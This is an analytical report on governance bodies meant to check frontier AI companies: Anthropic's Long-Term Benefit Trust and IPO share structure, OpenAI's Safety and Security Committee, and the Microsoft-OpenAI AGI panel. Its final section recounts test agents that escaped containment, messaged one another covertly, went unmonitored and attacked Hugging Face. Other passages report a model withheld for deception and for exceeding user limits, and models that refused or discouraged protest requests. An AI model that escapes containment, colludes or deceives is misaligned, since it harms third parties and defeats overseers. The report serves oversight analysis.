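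**A post is much easier to judge than a training run.** The post already exists, and a user who notices its removal can appeal. People outside the company may not know that a training run has begun, so the company would have to notify the panel itself. The Board would also be too slow, since it can take six months to choose and decide a case, longer than many training runs last. Even its 30-day urgent procedure would take too long in the middle of a run. A ruling before the run started would miss much of the risk, as an early ethics review would.

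The decision to release a finished model suits such a panel better. The panel could judge whether the test results meet the conditions in the company's safety framework, much as the Board judges whether a post breaks Meta's content rules. Complaints about banned accounts, or about a chatbot's refusal to answer, would suit it better still. These uses all fit Yoshino and Lemos's call for bodies that take "specific decisions". However, a release ruling would need much more technical expertise than the Board has, and a mistake could be harder to reverse than a wrongly deleted post.

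The larger difficulty is that letting a panel stop a training run would require an AI company to give up far more power than Meta did. Meta let the Board make final decisions about individual posts but kept final authority over policy. A training run is more like a policy than a post, because it shapes every answer the model later gives. The Board's 200 decisions are therefore poor evidence that an AI company would obey such a panel, and Meta's conduct in January 2025 suggests that executives bypass a panel when the decision matters most to them.

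**Human rights law suits some AI questions much better than others.** It has a developed test for limits on speech, which must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. The Board applied human rights standards to AI in July 2026, when it asked ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for material such as protest materials and satire about various governments. The models were more likely to tell users not to protest when the government in question restricts speech. They often cited local laws when refusing, although the researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal way to make the companies act on its findings.

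Human rights law is less help with a model that might assist someone in making a biological weapon. The right to life is clearly relevant, but a panel can't use it to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such misuse is acceptable, or which laboratory test would measure that chance. The panel would also need technical thresholds. Yoshino and Lemos leave room for these by accepting a company's own commitments as a standard, but the company must then be prevented from loosening a threshold just before a model fails it. One remedy would be to judge each model by the framework in force when its training began.

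**Publication is harder too, though probably manageable.** The Board can safely include most posts in its rulings once it has removed personal details. Evidence about a frontier model might include a working method for bypassing its safeguards or a description of how the company protects its weights. The panel could publish the question, the standard, the result, its main reasons and any dissent, and keep the dangerous details in a confidential annex. Readers would then have to take part of the reasoning on trust, and later panels would have less precedent to follow. The Board's charter forbids members to disclose Meta's proprietary information unless Meta and the Board have agreed. An AI company with the same right could label an embarrassing test result proprietary, so someone independent of the company should settle disputes over what goes into the annex.

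Binding outside panels thus look promising for handling users' complaints and possible for decisions about releases, but weak for overseeing training runs. An article in Just Security favours several layers of outside oversight, with independent boards alongside civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. No single panel would then need expertise in both free speech and biological weapons, but it would remain unclear which of these bodies, if any, could give the company orders.

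### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main business partner and a large shareholder, agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Microsoft, 2025). AGI is roughly an AI system that can match people across most intellectual work, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it.

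A great deal of money depended on whether the panel found that AGI had arrived. Until it arrived, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and was the exclusive cloud provider for its programming interface. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Edwards (2025) reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the finding would also change how the companies shared revenue. OpenAI could therefore gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could gain from denying it. TechRadar noted that under the new agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had arrived.

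The panel would settle a question between two companies, and only after OpenAI had made its claim. The announcement gave the panel no say over whether OpenAI could train or release the model, and did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. People outside the two companies would have learned something important from an honest verdict, but the agreement gave them no way to ask for one.

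The arrangement lasted about six months. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause, the companies said their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On April 27 they announced another amendment, which let OpenAI sell all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the AGI deal had also ended, which left the panel without a purpose.

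Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the panel whenever they both wanted to, because it was set up by a private contract between them. Meta would find it harder to take powers away from the Oversight Board, because the bylaws require two-thirds of the Board's members to consent before Meta can remove an authority it has granted. Meta can still let the Board's funding run out.

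## A trust that elects the directors: Anthropic

The AGI panel lost its purpose when two companies changed a contract. Anthropic tried to make its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, harder to discard by giving it a special share in the company. The trust cannot stop a release or dismiss an executive, but it elects directors to the board, which can do both. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public under a new share structure that gives its seven co-founders a strong position alongside the trust.

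### Why Anthropic created the trust

When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance neglects the general public, which cannot bargain with a company as its customers, workers and suppliers can. Economists call a company's effects on such outsiders, such as pollution from a factory, externalities. Anthropic expected AI to have larger externalities than any earlier technology, both good and bad, and thought laws and social norms had not caught up.

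Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh these effects against profit. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. The company therefore created a stockholder that had the same purpose as the company but no financial interest in its success. It had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Before the committee was due to elect a director in 2023, Anthropic worked with lawyers to find and fix weaknesses in the design.

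An ordinary trust serves particular beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal, in this case the benefit of humanity. Because it has no beneficiaries who could complain to a court, someone else must be able to enforce its terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company take the trustees to court, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

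Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events rather than everyday business. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first.

### From one director to a majority

The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic phased this power in. Morley and colleagues describe a board of five on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The gradual start gave the company time to correct an untested design. It also reflected Anthropic's view that a young company works best with few parties involved and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

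The board later grew to seven, so a majority now takes four directors. In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. It listed the whole board but did not say who had appointed each member. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous author called loops worked this out from the company's founding certificate:

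- The trust elected Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. It also controlled the seat of Jay Kreps, the fourth member of the majority.
- Holders of common stock elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.
- Investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi.

The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust. His place on the list is inferred from the other seats, which were all accounted for.

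The trust's directors lost their majority in May 2026, when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7, so for more than four months the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive and a director, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. The trust could have restored its majority by electing a replacement, so it was at least partly responsible for the delay.

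Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. This notice doesn't let the trustees veto the plan, but it gives them time to speak to the directors they elected, who may be able to block it on the board.

### Who the trustees are and what they may ask

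Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before an appointment and consider their views, but they need not follow those views.

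Two of the five soon left. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. For a time the trust had only three members. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, citing his background in law, governance and international affairs. In July 2026 it announced that Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined (Anthropic, 2026). The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

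By late October the trust had four members and an empty seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Shah was the only one of the original five still serving, and Cuéllar had also left.

Trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or because the request would take unreasonable expense or effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the trust. On paper, this is a much stronger right than most advisory boards have. But trustees have to know what to ask for, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere.

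### The founders' share and the public offering

Anthropic filed its registration statement for the share sale, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
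| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how to vote the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among the Class A votes.

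This arrangement separates the founders' influence from their wealth. Counting some options, each founder has an interest in roughly 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and could do so without losing control of general votes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

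The trust's share has no expiry date, but founder control can end. The process starts if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that Anthropic takes back the Class F share, without paying for it, after a further 450 days. The founders' special vote could therefore last for about 18 months after their number fell below three. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

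Anthropic also plans to divide the directors at that point into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. A hostile investor who won every open seat in one year would gain only about a third of the board.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking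 IPO*). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the co-founders and larger holders must wait up to 365 days. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

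The money makes Anthropic less dependent on its next investor, but its spending plans make it more so. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Directors deciding whether to delay a profitable model will have these bills in mind, whether or not the trust elected them.

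Listing also makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Delaware's $2 million ownership threshold for listed companies equaled about 24,000 shares at the offer price, far fewer than 2% of the total. Stockholders could sue directors for neglecting the public, but they have a stronger financial motive to sue them for neglecting profit.

### How much of the board does the trust control?

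The Tech Portal reports that the trust's single share elects four of the seven directors. The S-1 qualifies this, stating that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up the majority.

One exception could matter a great deal. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects only three directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join the board or lose the seat. HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee. On this account, the seats divide as follows:

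| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 1 | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| 3 | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |

If this is right, neither the trust nor the founders alone can fill a majority of the board. The trust has a majority only in that it nominates four of the directors.

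Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company." The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, so the trust's power helped give her a say over one of the trust's own nominees.

The founders also gained power from investors. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors so that their views would be represented "into the future". The Class F share now carries a majority of the votes for each of the three directors whom the trust does not elect, so the founders can choose all of them.

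### Changing or overriding the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route closes once the trust can elect a majority of the board. Otherwise the trustees could rewrite their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.
3. A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' agreement.

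Anthropic calls the last route a "failsafe". According to its 2023 account, stockholders can change the trust or its powers over the trustees' objections if "sufficiently large supermajorities" of them agree. The threshold rises as the trust gains power, because the company will have more experience by then and the stakes will be higher. Neither 2023 account gives a percentage.

The certificate in force before the share sale gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, according to loops, and turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

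*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which give their holders no money and few votes. It would also mean the founders need allies, since they cannot hold Class E shares themselves.

It is uncertain whether employees would restrain the founders in a crisis. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some might side with the trust. But they work for the founders and own stock that could fall if a release is delayed. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, staff who held valuable equity joined the pressure campaign that brought him back five days later (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*).

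### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose the seven-member board votes four to three to release a risky model. The three directors elected by stockholders vote in favour, as does one director whom the trust put forward. The trustees want to remove her because they think she ignored serious warnings, but the founders think she was right.

1. **The trustees learn of the decision.** They may hear about it from the directors who voted against, or by asking the company for its test results. An ordinary product release may not be among the actions that require advance notice. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could be another source, if its contract allowed it to speak to the trustees.

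2. **They try persuasion.** The trustees can advise the board and ask it to reconsider, but they cannot suspend the release while they talk. If the board is unmoved, the model may reach customers before the trustees have decided what to do.

3. **They vote to remove her.** With four trustees in office, the vote could split two to two. If they agree and she holds one of the three seats that the trust controls alone, she is out, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count. If she holds the seat that needs the nominating committee's consent, the founders may be able to keep her there. The trustees could not remove any of the other three directors who voted for the release, because stockholders elect those.

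4. **They elect a successor.** A gap would be dangerous for the trust. With her seat empty, the board could divide three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie if that rule from the earlier certificate still applies. The trustees would do better to have a successor ready before they remove her.

5. **The new board votes again.** The successor could turn a four-to-three vote for the release into a four-to-three vote against it. But she owes her duties to the company and may decide, after reading the evidence, that the release was reasonable. The trust picks directors and cannot tell them how to vote.

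6. **Management carries out the decision, or refuses.** If the chief executive defies the board, a majority of directors can dismiss him from that post. The trust cannot. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. Even after his dismissal he could stay on the board, because the founders' votes elect him as a director.

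7. **The founders respond.** They could ask employees to help them override the trust. The company could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement, though it would presumably have to show that the trustees had broken it. Replacing the three stockholder-elected directors would achieve nothing, since those directors already agree with the founders.

The trust can therefore win this dispute if the director holds the right kind of seat and her successor agrees with the trustees, but probably not in time to prevent the release. The company could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not undo any harm users had already caused. The threat of removal may be more useful than removal, because a director who expects the trustees to object has a reason to study the warnings before she votes.

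People who know the structure well have disagreed about how far such a conflict could go. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening. Israel was right that the trustees cannot fire anyone, but a board majority can, and the trust has a large say in who forms that majority.

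### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Secrecy makes most of the other objections harder to settle. In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust seems to be a party. The voting agreement might bind the trust to choose directors in a certain way, or it might be harmless, but readers of the certificate could not tell which. Anthropic had described the trust's main features in 2023, but a summary is a poor substitute for the documents because the trust's power depends on exact percentages and exceptions. loops thought the share sale might lead to the documents' release.

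Critics worry that trustees with one-year terms may avoid conflict because they must soon seek another term. Morley and colleagues defend the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. Fellow trustees decide on reappointment, so the company cannot simply drop an inconvenient trustee. Turnover is a more practical concern, because new trustees need time to learn how Anthropic operates and empty seats leave fewer people to share the work. Four of the five original trustees left within about three years, at least two of them because of other work.

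*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focuses on the override, since trustees whom stockholders can overrule may never dare to oppose them. Anthropic replies that nobody should make an untested body permanent. It called the trust an experiment, and in 2023 it was not yet ready to recommend it to other companies. A badly chosen group of trustees that elects its own successors could do great damage if nobody could correct it. That is a good reason to have some override, but a weaker reason to let the founders and their employees use one, because the trust is supposed to check the company they run.

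Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano, the only founding trustee who came from an organisation devoted to AI alignment, left in 2024. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. The directors the trust elected have mostly run large organisations.

Anthropic values this kind of experience. When Narasimhan joined, Daniela Amodei noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. She welcomed Bernanke for his knowledge of how economies react to disruption. Trustees who mainly choose directors may need sound judgment of people more than the ability to read a model's test results, but someone on the board still has to understand those results. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and according to The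 Standard its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

Outside experts also doubt that the wider structure will hold when safety becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will be when public benefit and profit conflict. The few other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and offer little guidance. In the same report, law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter to explain what the legal form can do. He argued that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they distrusted him with a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider more than the price.

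On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as less ambitious. In his view, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The trustees could elect directors who take Amodei's promise seriously, but they could not enforce it themselves.

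The trust's public record consists of appointments. Its supporters and critics base their arguments on its rules and the people it has chosen, and neither side cites a release, training run or contract that the trust is known to have stopped or changed. The trustees also advise the board and management, so they may have influenced Anthropic in private. Directors may also have acted differently because they knew who could remove them. Outsiders would not know about either effect unless Anthropic or the trust disclosed it.

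## A nonprofit committee that can stop a release: OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's trust can change who sits on the board, but it cannot stop a release. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in October 2025, two years after the nonprofit's board used a much greater power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated within days.

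### The dismissal of Sam Altman

From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit managed all of OpenAI. It had set up a commercial subsidiary to pay for its research. Investors could earn profits up to a cap set by the nonprofit, but had no vote on its board. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them and telling staff and investors little more.

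More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and many employees held equity they expected to sell soon at a high price. Some investors considered suing the board. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

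The directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion. But they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company, and a nonprofit in charge of a company without staff or funding could have done little for its mission. They also lost whatever support they might have won by explaining their decision.

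WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode did not test a safety decision. Halting one model is also a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, because employees keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. A committee that published a good reason for a halt might have the support of many employees.

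### How OpenAI restructured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a charity working in areas such as health care, education and science, with no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the restructuring because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit and held charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a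 half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee that had campaigned against the change, compares the old structure with the first proposal and the result:

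| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of the company's directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
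| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The coalition considered the result much better than the proposal but worse than what OpenAI had before. A new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, has taken over running the business from the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

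The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% of the ordinary shares. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or (with some exceptions for acquisitions) create other shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

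Other shareholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. The shareholders could not choose the replacements. Still, a director who puts safety far ahead of revenue has to consider how investors might respond, as well as the Foundation.

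### The committee's powers on paper

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

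Anthropic's directors have no such rule and, like directors of other public benefit corporations, may weigh profit against safety in every decision. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI, unusually, has written that claim into an agreement with a public official who can go to court over it.

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issue". Shortening a new model's testing surely counts as one. Ordering chips that the company can pay for only by launching that model on time might not, although it could put more pressure on the testers than any direct instruction. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

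The Safety and Security Committee is the main safeguard behind this duty. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can require the company to reduce a risk. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The committee is part of the Foundation, whose contract with the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The memorandum ties this right to the committee's earlier practice and to a board resolution of September 15, 2024. Neither the resolution nor the contract was public in September 2026, so outsiders could not tell exactly which actions needed the committee's approval.

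Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security. But if management doesn't tell the company's board about a problem, the memorandum does not entitle him to hear about it either.

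The committee can ask for help because the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. Both steps would probably need the support of the Foundation's board, and almost all of its members also sit on the company's board.

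### What the two states can do

The main outside check on this arrangement is the attorneys general, elected officials who own no shares and to whom OpenAI's Foundation answers. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, answers to the company and some of its stockholders. In principle, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or for keeping company directors who undermine the mission.

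The memorandum gives California several further rights:

- Senior managers of the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.
- The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
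- Bonta may hire experts to review such a transaction, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.
- The Foundation must also warn his office before it materially changes the committee's authority.

These rights provide information but no veto, so Bonta would have to persuade a judge to stop a change he opposed. But the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop it as easily as OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI panel. It also sends disputes to a San Francisco court, which employees cannot sway by threatening to resign.

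### Two requests for delay

Almost everything the public knows about the committee's use of its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

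The testimony shows that the committee does more than read reports, but omits which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, what worried the members and what changed before release. It is also unclear whether both requests came after the restructuring, since the committee already existed in 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or equally that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive, such as giving up a flagship model.

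The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A team that expects the committee to ask for a missing test has a reason to run it beforehand, and outsiders could not count the releases that improved this way.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late summer 2026, OpenAI held back more of its work than Kolter had described in May. In August it paused many training and testing jobs for Astra, its most advanced series of models, until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Later that month it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

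Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the last of these decisions in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set and for telling them accurately what it had done. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors. He credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

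It is unclear whether the committee played any part in these decisions. Kolter's two formal requests cannot be among them, because he testified months earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms the pauses and explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches the public. It says the company's conclusions "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. That wording could describe a committee that approves every important step or one that hears about some of them afterwards.

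Management may have acted because it expected the committee to refuse, because the committee told it to, or because it reached the same conclusion alone. The public is equally safe in all three cases this time, but the difference would matter the next time, when management might want to go ahead. A short public notice whenever the committee requires a delay would show whether the committee had intervened, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

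### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over a long period without step-by-step instructions. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to examine its records, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack. The agents stole internal credentials from Hugging Face, copied private code and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

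Not For Private Gain (2026) pieced together what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand from the company's reports and the press:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents exchanged messages on an improvised board | One team noticed in May but did not understand what it meant |
| June 27 | Agents behaved suspiciously | Responders traced the behaviour to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
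| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired the system, which also erased the message board |
| July 7 | Agents found another way to communicate | The company resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | The company did not realise for about a week that its models were responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out | |

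OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they did not run on these evaluations. An employee conceded that related incidents had been "happening for a while". Staff who saw only part of what was happening in May could not have known how it would end, though the warnings look obvious in hindsight. But by July 7 the company knew that its agents had caused a crash, and it restarted the evaluations after a repair.

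Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether any of this reached the committee before the attack. OpenAI announced afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation, which is a sensible role but came too late to prevent the damage.

The incident showed the limits of a power to halt releases, because the harm happened while OpenAI was testing models it had not released. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could probably have demanded better containment or a stop to the evaluations, but only if it knew there was a problem. Responders who considered the June activity minor had no reason to report it to the company's directors, and Kolter is entitled only to the information those directors receive. Requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment directly to the committee would close this gap better than a stronger veto would.

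Not For Private Gain lists the duty to consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. The evidence for that is thin, because the duty binds the company's directors, and staff far below them made the known decisions in May, June and July. Although bad containment does not show that any director weighed profit against safety, it does suggest that a rule about what directors may consider has little effect on decisions that never come before them.

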